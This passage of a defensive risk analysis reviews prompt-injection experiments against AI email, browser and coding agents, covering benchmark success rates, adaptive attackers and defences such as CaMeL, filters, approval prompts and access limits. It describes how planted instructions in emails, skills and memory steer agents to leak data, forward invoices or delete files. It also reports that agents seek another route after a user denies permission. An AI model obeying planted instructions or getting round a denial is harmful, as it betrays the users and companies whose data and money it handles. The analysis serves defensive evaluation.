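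This could easily hide a careful attacker who sends one email to one company, but it is much less likely to hide a mass campaign, because those are repetitive. Microsoft found a very large one while searching for something else.

The last possibility is that vendors' patches and better models have kept attackers out. Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaws before researchers published the details, so a criminal who copied EchoLeak from the published account would have failed.

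A public challenge gives this explanation some support. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a challenge in which anyone could email an AI agent and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none succeeded. Irarrázaval credits the model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist prompt injection.

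Attacks in the challenge were easier to resist than attacks in real office work would be, though. The agent was told not to answer email, whereas an employee's assistant has to deal with whatever arrives. After about 500 emails, it also recorded in its memory that it was probably part of a security exercise. For part of the test, it read messages in batches, and the obvious attacks made it more suspicious of the others until Irarrázaval had it read each one separately. In a real inbox, an attack may be the only hostile message in a week.

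Security fixes explain the lack of known victims better than they explain the lack of attempts. Spammers keep sending messages that filters catch, so if many criminals were trying to hijack assistants and failing, email companies should be seeing the failed attempts, but they report few. Microsoft also was not always quick to fix Copilot.

Low interest among attackers is therefore probably the main reason, though poor detection means that a small number of skilled attacks could have gone unnoticed. That is a weak basis for rating a tool as low-risk, because attackers can become more interested without any change to the tool. If this explanation is right, attempts should increase as more companies let agents handle their mail. The forum advertisements and the two October campaigns are consistent with that, but they are only a few reports from companies that sell email security. Microsoft,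 Google and OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing how often their assistants retrieve planted instructions from customers' mail and how often they follow them.

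## Experiments on how often models obey planted instructions

Claude Opus 4.6 withstood more than 6,000 emails in Irarrázaval's public challenge but had mixed results in its developer's tests. VentureBeat reports that planted instructions failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task, the kind of attacker and the number of attempts.

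### How a test works

A tester gives an AI agent an ordinary task, such as finding an invoice in a mailbox and paying it. The agent reads the mail through a tool, and the tester has planted an instruction in the text the tool returns. The instruction asks for something the user never requested, such as a payment to a different account. The tester then scores separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

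Neither score is enough by itself. An agent that refuses to act on any email is safe from instructions planted there, but it can't do useful work with email. A weak model can also look secure if it tries to follow the planted instruction but lacks the skill to carry it out.

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, became the best-known test of this kind. Its 97 user tasks are set in a simulated office, Slack workspace, travel agency and bank, and combining them with attackers' goals produces 629 security cases. After each run, software checks the simulated mailbox or bank account instead of relying on the agent's report of what it did. GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, completed 69% of the tasks when there was no attack and followed the planted instruction in about half of the security cases.

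AgentDojo came with ready-made attacks, and a model could score well by resisting only those. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that it had worked with testers from its British counterpart to write new attacks against an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one 81%.

Developers have since moved to harder tests. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models almost always pass them. The newer tests use attacks that people wrote for public competitions, or an automated attacker that learns from its failures.

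### Filters, labels and training

A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that checks text before the main model reads it or the answer before it goes out. One filter in the AgentDojo study cut the attack success rate to about 8%, but it also blocked so much harmless text that GPT-4o completed only 41% of its ordinary tasks.

Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, combined three checks that screened the user's input, ranked retrieved documents below the operator's instructions, and inspected the output. On a mix of 5,080 harmless and hostile samples, the three checks together reduced the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%, while the best single check reduced it to 38.6%. The combined system wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless samples.

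The three models in that experiment (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B) are old, so the 71.4% starting point is a poor guide to current products. The drop also combines results for attacks typed by the user and attacks hidden in documents. The experiment still supports using more than one filter, since a check on the user's message cannot catch an instruction that arrives later in a retrieved file.

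Another defence marks outside text as data, for instance by putting special characters around it and telling the model not to follow any instructions between them. In the AgentDojo study, this lowered the attack success rate only to about 42%, though the agent could still do its job. The rotation that Zverev and colleagues applied to data tokens is a stronger form of this defence because it marks each token in the model's internal representation.

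Marking works only if the developer knows which text is data, but a skill, the kind of instruction file that PromptArmor used against Claude Cowork, consists entirely of instructions the agent is supposed to follow. In *SKILL-INJECT*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one of those instructions is hostile. They ran 202 combinations of a task and a planted instruction, across 23 skills, on widely used coding agents and scored the user's task and the attacker's separately.

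Some of the planted instructions were plainly harmful, such as those to delete files, while others were harmful only in some contexts. For example, copying every finished document to an outside server is sensible if the company has approved the server as a backup, but it is theft if the company has not. The researchers tested these context-dependent instructions with a company policy that allowed the action, with one that prohibited it, and with no policy. They counted copying the files as correct under the first policy and as a failure under the second.

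Schmotz and colleagues measured attack success rates of up to 80%. For most models, more than half of the plainly harmful instructions succeeded at least once in five runs, in which the researchers varied the skill, the user's task and the position of the hostile line. They conclude that neither larger models nor simple filters will solve the problem, because whether an instruction is harmful depends on what the organisation permits. Even a better model cannot determine which backup server a company has approved, for example. The rates may be out of date, since the tests used the models of early 2026.

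Developers can also train a model to ignore instructions in outside text. OpenAI uses an automated attacker to keep generating new attacks, and trains its models to resist them while still finishing the user's task. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect attacks the model withstood in the company's own test rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means successful attacks fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480. OpenAI used the same family of automated attackers for training and for this test, so an attacker using different methods might succeed more often.

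### What happened to twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested how well 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by a user to make a model break its own safety rules) hold up against an attacker who studies them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The defences included filters, ways of marking or repeating instructions, and specially trained models. Most of the papers that introduced them had reported attack success rates near zero.

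Nasr and colleagues then let the attacker revise each attack after seeing its result, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human contestants. Most of the defences now failed more than 90% of the time. On AgentDojo, the success rate against two defences that relied on prompting rose from as little as 1% with fixed attacks to over 95% with adaptive ones.

These attackers had advantages a criminal may lack. They could make many attempts and see how the system responded, and several of the defences protected models that were already dated. A fraudster who emails a stranger's assistant usually learns nothing from a failure, so the 90% figures don't predict how often attacks on an office tool will succeed. But they show that the near-zero rates in the original papers measured resistance to old attacks, and that those rates are a poor guide to how well a defence will resist a motivated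 attacker who invents a new one.

### Current models against a fixed set of attacks

The most widely reported benchmark for current models comes from Gray Swan, a company that organises competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. Gray Swan built it with help from model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The tests cover agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer through its screen, and the attackers' goals include stealing data, destroying it and moving money. The benchmark measures the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts.

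Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that planted instructions succeeded against the model at a rate of 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. At fifteen attempts, the rate was 6.5% for its predecessor, Fable 5, and 4.8% for Claude Opus 5. Among other developers' models in the comparison, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, 9.2%, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. Two days later, OpenAI reported a rate of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

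The gap between 1.0% and 8.5% is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The two companies used slightly different sets of attacks (1,804 and 1,810) and different safeguards. Anthropic turned off its protections against prompt injection but left on its general misuse filters, while OpenAI tested a version with safeguards enabled. Gray Swan ran the tests, which makes them more independent than tests run by a developer, but the developers published these results.

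New models also have an advantage because they face attacks that people designed for other models. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several of the models in its competitions. Models that took part tend to do worse because contestants wrote attacks specifically for them, so Anthropic leaves them out of its comparison. A new model's score may get worse once people have had time to study it.

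The benchmark changes too. When Anthropic released Opus 5, The Decoder reported rates after fifteen attempts of 2.0% for that model and 2.8% for Fable 5. The higher figures in the later system card came from a version of the test that had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and in which some requests went to a different Claude model. Someone comparing the two reports could easily conclude that Opus 5 had become less secure.

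OpenAI ran another test in which the planted text came from other AI agents. An agent with a browsing task could find a simulated message board whose posts urged it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the posts. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% figure does not estimate how often Sol would follow such posts in ordinary use. Astra did much better than Sol on both this test and Gray Swan's.

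### The same model against attackers who learn

Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give "a false sense of security", and its system card also includes tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Shade practises on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gets 200 attempts at each scenario against the new one. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1. The extra safeguards are classifiers that look for planted instructions in tool results and, in the browser test, a second classifier that can block a dangerous action.

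| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed attacks from competitions | Up to 15 | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 attempts | Not reported |
| Coding | Shade, earlier version | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding | Shade, stronger version | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
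| Operating a computer through its screen | Shade | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | No change |
| Using a browser | Attacks developed against an older Claude model | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | No successes |

Attempts against one product succeeded from less than 0.1% to 57% of the time, depending on the test. A change of attacker alone can account for most of such a difference. In the same 40 coding scenarios against Opus 5, the earlier version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts, while the stronger version, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%.

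Anthropic considers the Shade coding tests a stress test rather than a forecast. Shade trains on the same scenarios it is tested on, whereas a real attacker doesn't know how the target has set up its assistant, and 200 attempts on one company would give its security staff many chances to notice. But Shade practised on older models and did not adapt to Fable 5.1 itself, so the tests also don't show the worst an attacker could do.

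Much of the 57% is due to a second model. Fable 5.1's filters look for requests related to cyberattacks or biological weapons and can pass a request to an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was against that model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests directly and followed no planted instructions.

Those 2,826 requests are weaker evidence than they seem, because the filters may have diverted the most dangerous ones. In the browser test, where the filters diverted far fewer sessions, 8 of the 29 successful attacks worked on Fable 5.1. Which model an attack succeeded on hardly matters to a customer. A company that approved a tool because it runs on Fable 5.1 may sometimes be relying on Opus 4.8 to resist a stranger's instructions. In those cases, the filters, which guard against a different danger,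 have increased the company's exposure to planted instructions.

The results most relevant to email assistants are those for agents that call tools. On Gray Swan's benchmark, no attack on such agents succeeded against Fable 5.1 within fifteen attempts. This is encouraging, but the benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, and the system card's tests with Shade cover only coding and computer use. Opus 5's coding results show how much tests with fixed attacks or a weaker attacker can understate the risk.

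All these figures describe models from September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November. The Gemini model in the comparison also predates Google's Gemini 4 family. An organisation that uses a success rate in its risk assessment would need to update the rate every few months and whenever the vendor switches the tool to a new model.

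### What repeated attempts add up to

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the result of one attempt has no effect on the others. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all of *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, since the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Reducing the success rate to 0.1% lowers the attacker's chance to about 10%, but making 1,000 attempts raises it to about 63% again.

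Real attempts are not independent, so the formula overestimates how many scenarios will have at least one successful attack. In Anthropic's tests, the earlier version of Shade had a 9.26% success rate. At that rate, the formula predicts at least one success in practically every scenario after 200 attempts, but Shade succeeded in only 31 of the 40. For Opus 5, with a 2.68% rate, the formula predicts a success in more than 99% of scenarios, and the actual figure was 27 of 40. The US AI Safety Institute found the same pattern in January 2025, when repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, while the formula predicts nearly 100%.

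Attacks succeed repeatedly in some scenarios and fail every time in others. Sending the same email to the same assistant a hundred times is therefore much closer to making one attempt than a hundred. Putting the average success rate into the formula for repeated attempts overstates the chance of breaking into any particular system.

If an attacker learns from each failure, however, *p* rises as the attack goes on, and the formula with the initial *p* gives too low a result. Aim's researchers spent about three months on Copilot before they had EchoLeak, and an observer could not have predicted the last attempt's result from the first few. Defenders learn as well, and repeated attempts may lead a company to block the sender or a vendor to fix the flaw.

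Anthropic points out that a single email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. If those agents run on the same model with the same settings, they will tend to fail together. The average number of successes is still the number of emails times the success rate, so a rate of 0.1% means one success per thousand emails over the long run. But those successes may be spread unevenly, with no victims in many campaigns and then hundreds in one. A company whose staff all use the same assistant has to plan for hundreds of simultaneous compromises.

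### Whether better models will be enough

The case for optimism is mainly that models are improving quickly. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded less than a third as often against GPT-6 Astra as against GPT-5.6 Sol, and less than a sixth as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. After Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, The Decoder suggested that the model may have solved prompt injection in browsers. Fable 5.1 with its full safeguards also had no failures in the later browser test. Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed at most 3.9% of real planted text in any page format, which suggests that ordinary criminals are less capable than Gray Swan's contestants. If so, today's best models may already stop most of the attacks they encounter.

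Email users accept a similar arrangement with spam. No filter catches all of it, but filters catch enough to keep email usable, and spammers' costs rise as filters improve. On this view, prompt injection will become another background risk that vendors keep low without eliminating it.

Willison has long held that 99% is a failing grade in security because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. An attacker who finds a one-in-a-thousand failure can repeat it on purpose, whereas a random fault would keep occurring at about that rate.

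A test can also return a result of zero when some scenarios are vulnerable. If 2% of all browser scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 110 would include none of them about one time in nine. More capable models are not always more secure. Claude Opus 5 followed planted instructions in 90.93% of attempts by the stronger version of Shade, compared with 19.47% for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model. Security seems to depend on specific training and safeguards, which a vendor has to maintain with each release.

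The optimists are probably right about the number of incidents. Most attackers send crude instructions indiscriminately, and a model that resists nearly all of them will prevent many incidents. The sceptics have the better argument about skilled attackers with a valuable target. The best results for current models come from tests with fixed attacks, and Opus 5's failure rate rose more than thirtyfold in the one change of attacker that Anthropic reports.

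Whether a low success rate is acceptable depends on how much harm one successful attack could do. For a tool that summarises public web pages, one successful attack in every thousand attempts may be tolerable. For an assistant that can search a finance director's mailbox and send what it finds, a single successful attack may cause a serious loss, even if every earlier attempt failed. A model that is better at resisting planted instructions makes that loss less likely, but reducing the size of the loss requires restricting what the assistant can read or send.

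## Experiments on designs that limit what a misled assistant can do

A restriction reduces the possible loss only if it still works after a planted instruction has misled the model. An email assistant that is limited to writing to colleagues only by a line in its prompt should be rated as a tool that can write to anyone. Its rating for this risk should be lower if the mail software itself rejects outside addresses.

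Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose a similar rule in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Once an agent has read untrusted content, the system must make it impossible for that content to trigger a harmful action. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees of safety, and suggest building agents for narrower jobs.

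### CaMeL on an ordinary email task

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind. CaMeL builds on the proposal in Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) to divide the work between a model that can use tools and one that reads untrusted content.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design with a harmless request. A user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. One model, the planner, receives only this request and writes a short program that fetches the email, gets Bob's address from it and sends the reminder to that address. The planner never reads the email, so nothing in it can change the program.

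A quarantined model, which has no tools, then reads the email and returns an address. If the email contains a stranger's instruction to forward the whole inbox, the quarantined model may well be fooled, but it can't forward anything, and the program has no step that forwards the inbox.

The stranger could still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address, a weakness in Willison's original pattern. CaMeL deals with this by having ordinary software run the program and tag each piece of data. The tags record where the data came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Before sending the reminder, the software checks the tags against a rule written in code, such as one that lets the assistant write only to trusted recipients. If the address is unknown, the software can ask the user.

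CaMeL does not check whether the quarantined model's output is true. If the user asks for an invoice summary, a planted instruction can still change the total, as it did in Gibney's experiment. Tallam and Miller (2025) add in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL checks the data going into tools but not the assistant's final answer, so a summary could repeat a planted instruction and the user might carry it out.

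### What the protection costs

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two attacks succeeded in the original tests of CaMeL on AgentDojo. In one, the user had asked the assistant to make a payment by following instructions in a document that the attacker controlled. CaMeL's developers consider this outside what the design is meant to prevent. In the other, the assistant quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's software counted the quotation as a success for the attacker. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks.

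Other researchers retested CaMeL in 2026. *SecureClaw* (2026) covers all of AgentDojo, while Garby and colleagues used only its banking tasks. Chang and colleagues generated new cases to cover kinds of attack that existing benchmarks miss. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran CaMeL without any rules about data.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
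|---|---|---|---|
| All of AgentDojo | Not given | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| AgentDojo banking tasks | Not given | None in the runs that finished | 18 of 48 |
| Newly generated cases | 17.5% | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| Teams of agents, no data rules | 12.9% | 0.2% | 21.6 percentage points fewer than without CaMeL, on a separate benchmark |

The completion rates are not directly comparable because the models and settings differed. *SecureClaw* also promotes a competing system, which completed 59 of the 97 tasks, and tests a version of CaMeL adapted to its own set-up. The percentages from Chang and colleagues are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests they tested only about 40 cases. Still, in each test CaMeL stopped nearly all of these attacks and made the assistant considerably less useful.

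Much of the loss comes from fixing the plan in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that a tool's result often showed that the agent needed another step, but the program had no way to add one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had expected an email assistant to lose little, because its steps should seldom depend on what strangers write. That may be true of simple requests like the reminder to Bob, but it is less likely for a request to sort out whatever a customer's email is about.

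CaMeL's data rules reduce the number of completed tasks more than fixing the plan does. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack that Garby and colleagues examined, the attacker needed an action that would never be in the plan, such as a payment when the user had only asked for a summary of recent transactions. Fixing the plan is generally enough to stop those attacks. In the other 47, the plan could include an action the attacker wanted to misuse, so CaMeL needed its data rules. Turning those rules on roughly halved the number of completed tasks.

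Some of those tasks are impossible under a strict rule. If a user asks an assistant to pay the bill in a file, the amount and account number have to come from the file. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori whose planner can declare such data trusted before the agent reads it. Randori completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its rules on, and attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked for a payment that followed a file's instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Removing the exemption for trusted data blocked the attack but also stopped the agent from doing some legitimate work.

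In these tests, CaMeL gave the strongest models very little extra protection and clearly reduced the number of tasks they completed. Older models account for most of the 12.9% attack success rate in the team tests. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. With CaMeL, the two models' task completion rates fell by an average of 13.4 percentage points on the separate benchmark. But the attacks were AgentDojo's fixed set, and Opus 5's results against Shade showed how much a stronger attacker can raise a low success rate. CaMeL's advantage is that no wording can add a step to a plan the software has already fixed, and AgentDojo can't measure that advantage because current models already resist its attacks.

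The protection also depends on the software keeping track of all outside data. In the team tests, every attack that got past CaMeL succeeded because one agent included outside text in its instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues then made the agents send instructions and outside data separately. No attacks succeeded after that, but the teams' average task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than with ordinary CaMeL.

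Researchers are also extending the design. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before it runs. If a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, their software can detect at the start that the approval step is missing, while CaMeL might detect this only at the last step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Some manipulated images on the screen still misled the agent, and the paper warns that advertisers could use such images to direct agents to their products.

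Few buyers can get these designs in a finished product. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written after April 2026, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos found that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or Willison's pattern. The products McKerchar names include Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI.

### Simpler patterns for narrower tools

A tool with a narrow job may not need a design as elaborate as CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, including code-then-execute, of which CaMeL is an example. They reason through ten example tools without attacking working ones, so the table shows what each pattern should prevent, not measured results.

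| Pattern | What it forbids | Tools it suits | What usefulness it costs | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model may only choose from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Customer service chatbots with a few standard requests | Requests the developer did not foresee fail | Little, if every action on the list is safe |
| Plan-then-execute | Outside text may not add actions to the plan | Email and calendar assistants | The assistant cannot change course after reading something | Change the content of a planned email |
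| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or a number | CV screeners, product review tools | The task must split into separate documents and simple answers | Improve the result for its own document |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools may not read outside text, and the model that reads it has no tools | Email, booking and coding assistants | The planner has to work without seeing the content | Change the text that the planner passes on |
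| Code-then-execute | Outside text may not change a program that the model wrote in advance | Email and booking assistants | Tasks fail if their steps depend on what the assistant finds | Change data used by the program, unless other rules prevent it |
| Context-minimisation | The user's prompt may not influence how the model words the final answer | Customer service and medicine leaflet chatbots | Answers ignore details of how the user put the question | Distort the search that the prompt starts |

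With the map-reduce pattern, an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV can raise their own score but can't lower anyone else's. The employer still gets a false score, though the applicant could also have got one by lying in the CV.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests limits of this kind by assuming that the attacker already controls the model. The researchers inserted the attacker's actions directly into AgentDojo runs, and software outside the model decided whether to allow them. Across 609 combinations of task and attack, every attempt to steal data failed, but 18 other attacks succeeded. In four of the 18, the agent deleted a file because the rules did not cover reading something and then deleting. This kind of test is especially useful for a risk rating because the result doesn't depend on how well the current model resists planted instructions. It also shows that a limit outside the model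 covers only the actions its designer thought of.

### Read-only access, blocked links and approved recipients

If an assistant's account can read mail but not send or delete it, no email can make the assistant forward an invoice or empty an inbox. Read-only access does not prevent data leaks, though, as EchoLeak showed.

Blocking automatically loaded images and stopping the assistant from opening web pages by itself closes the routes that most of the Copilot attacks used. A vendor can also remove links altogether, as Amazon did. Users lose pictures and clickable sources, which is a minor loss if the assistant answers questions about a company's files. The restrictions do much more harm to a research assistant, which can't do its job without opening web pages.

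Another option is to let the assistant write only to approved recipients. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that limiting email to the user's own organisation would prevent data theft, but a misled assistant could still ask a colleague to approve something dangerous. The fake invoices that Sublime found in October 2026 contained instructions for email agents to forward them to an accounts-payable address, and a list of approved recipients would very likely include the company's accounts department.

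A recipient rule also fails when the user asks the assistant to answer the attacker's email, because the attacker is then the correct recipient. A planted instruction could make the assistant look up private information and hide it in the reply. To prevent this, the software has to check what the message contains and where that information came from, as CaMeL's data rules do.

### Whether people read what they approve

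Many products ask the user to confirm a risky action. This limit sits outside the model, but it works only if the user reads the request and can judge it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of this. Claude Code is the company's coding agent. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them it was about approvals. Partway through, Anthropic replaced one ordinary approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

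Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most approval requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had a reason to make human review look bad. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people whose own files are at risk may be more careful. But the command was obviously dangerous, and most planted instructions would lead to commands that look more routine.

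Records of ordinary use suggest the same problem less directly. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests, although most requests are probably harmless. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals turned off. But users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they read them, even if they often reject a plan because they want different software and not a safer action. Asking users to approve a whole plan before the agent reads any outside text may therefore work better than asking about each command.

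*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which AI agents mishandled files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do (a few reports fall into both groups). *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that approval requests in most products show a bare command on a single line.

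Better wording would not solve everything, because the information a user needs may not be in the action at all, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. A request to forward an invoice to the accounts department looks normal unless the user knows that a stranger's email prompted it. Refusing may not stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another route after a user denies permission.

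McKerchar recommends approving safe, frequent actions automatically and saving human approval for rare, irreversible ones. Anthropic's figures support asking for approval less often, but even early in a session the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. A confirmation step is therefore a weak reason to put a tool in a lower tier, particularly if the tool asks many times a day.

### What a buyer can set, and what only the vendor can

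A company that buys a finished assistant can usually choose which connectors to switch on. Its most reliable way to limit the assistant is to leave the mailbox disconnected. It can let the assistant read mail but not send it only if the vendor offers the two permissions separately.

Buyers have more control over an agent that runs on their own machines. McKerchar advises them to switch on the sandbox, which is off by default in most products, and to restrict or at least monitor outgoing traffic. They can also keep passwords in a separate program, so that the agent can use a service without seeing the password. In Claude Code, administrators can set the approval mode for the whole organisation and list actions that the automatic check should never approve, although that check is a classifier and can make mistakes.

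These measures take work and have gaps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. A sandbox also doesn't stop an agent from misusing access it needs for its job. A short list of approved websites prevents many leaks but also prevents open-ended research.

Buyers can do much less about an assistant that runs on the vendor's servers. For example, monitoring their own network would not have revealed ShadowLeak. Only the vendor can separate the planner from the model that reads email, tag data by its origin, or change how the assistant displays images. Buyers can turn on a protective option, such as those Microsoft reportedly added after EchoLeak, only if the vendor has built it.

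A limit described by a vendor can still fail, as Copilot's sandbox did in ReLeak. Before giving a tool a lower rating, a buyer should ask the vendor which limits would still hold if the model obeyed an attacker completely, and whether anyone has tested them that way, as *Bounded Agents* did. If the vendor can't answer, the buyer should assume that an attacker who plants an instruction can use all of the assistant's access.

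## Rules that count dangerous combinations of access

Even if a vendor can't say which limits would hold against a fully misled model, a buyer can still find out what kinds of access an assistant combines. Simon Willison and Meta have each published a rule that counts how many of three properties a tool has. The count doesn't depend on the tool's purpose, so an email assistant and a recruitment agent with the same access get the same result.

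### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining three things in one system: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of external communication that could carry stolen data. The post appeared on 16 June 2025, five days after Microsoft and Aim disclosed EchoLeak.

A thief who relies on planted text needs all three kinds of access. If the assistant reads no untrusted content, the thief's instruction never reaches the model. If it has no private data, the model may obey but has nothing worth stealing. If it can't communicate outward, the model may copy private emails into its answer, but only the user receives them. This reasoning assumes that the model obeys the thief completely, so it holds at any attack success rate and doesn't need revising when the vendor switches models.

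Willison argues that the only reliable way to prevent this kind of theft is to remove one of the three, and that outward communication is usually the easiest to remove. Vendors have mostly done so only after their products were found to be vulnerable. The June post lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from ChatGPT to Slack. Willison adds that vendors fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking outward communication.

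No vendor can do this for a combination that users put together themselves. Many assistants accept connectors built to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to other services, and users can mix connectors from different makers. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers, the programs that provide these links. It found 121 with a tool that brings in outside text, 149 with one that reads private data and 89 with one that has network access. So at most 89 servers, under 7%, could complete the trifecta alone. But a user who installs one of each kind completes it, and a company that reviews connectors one at a time could approve all three without noticing the combination.

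OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, follows the same reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that the mode limits browsing to stored copies of web pages so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Users lose some useful features, and OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most people. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* quotes the company's warning that data could still escape through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of capabilities or new techniques. Removing outward communication works only if the vendor has found every route out, which Microsoft had not done before EchoLeak.

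The trifecta covers only data theft. When a calendar invitation made Google Assistant operate devices in a home, the attacker didn't need to steal any data. Willison acknowledged this gap in November 2025 and thought some of the risks the trifecta omits were worse than theft.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published on 31 October 2025, recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties within a session until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. The properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. Changing state means making a lasting change, such as deleting a file or making a payment.

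A session lasts until the agent restarts with a fresh context window, which no longer contains the earlier text. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously and needs supervision, either from a person who approves its actions or through "another reliable means of validation".

An agent can sometimes change which two properties it has partway through a session. In Meta's example, it browses the web with no access to internal systems, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens them. The switch has to be one-way, because if the agent regained its connection, an instruction it had picked up from a web page could make it send the internal data out.

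A new session helps only if nothing hostile carries over from the old one. In the CoSnitch attack, a web page planted an instruction in Copilot's long-term memory. Ordinary documents can also carry instructions between sessions. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes a finding by Håkon Måløy that instructions hidden in a source document could make Copilot for Word copy them into the user's draft. An employee's report could then misdirect a colleague's assistant in a later session. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix before Måløy's account came out in July 2026, but no measure yet covered the whole class of attack. Anything an agent writes after reading a stranger's text should count as untrusted input the next time an agent reads it.

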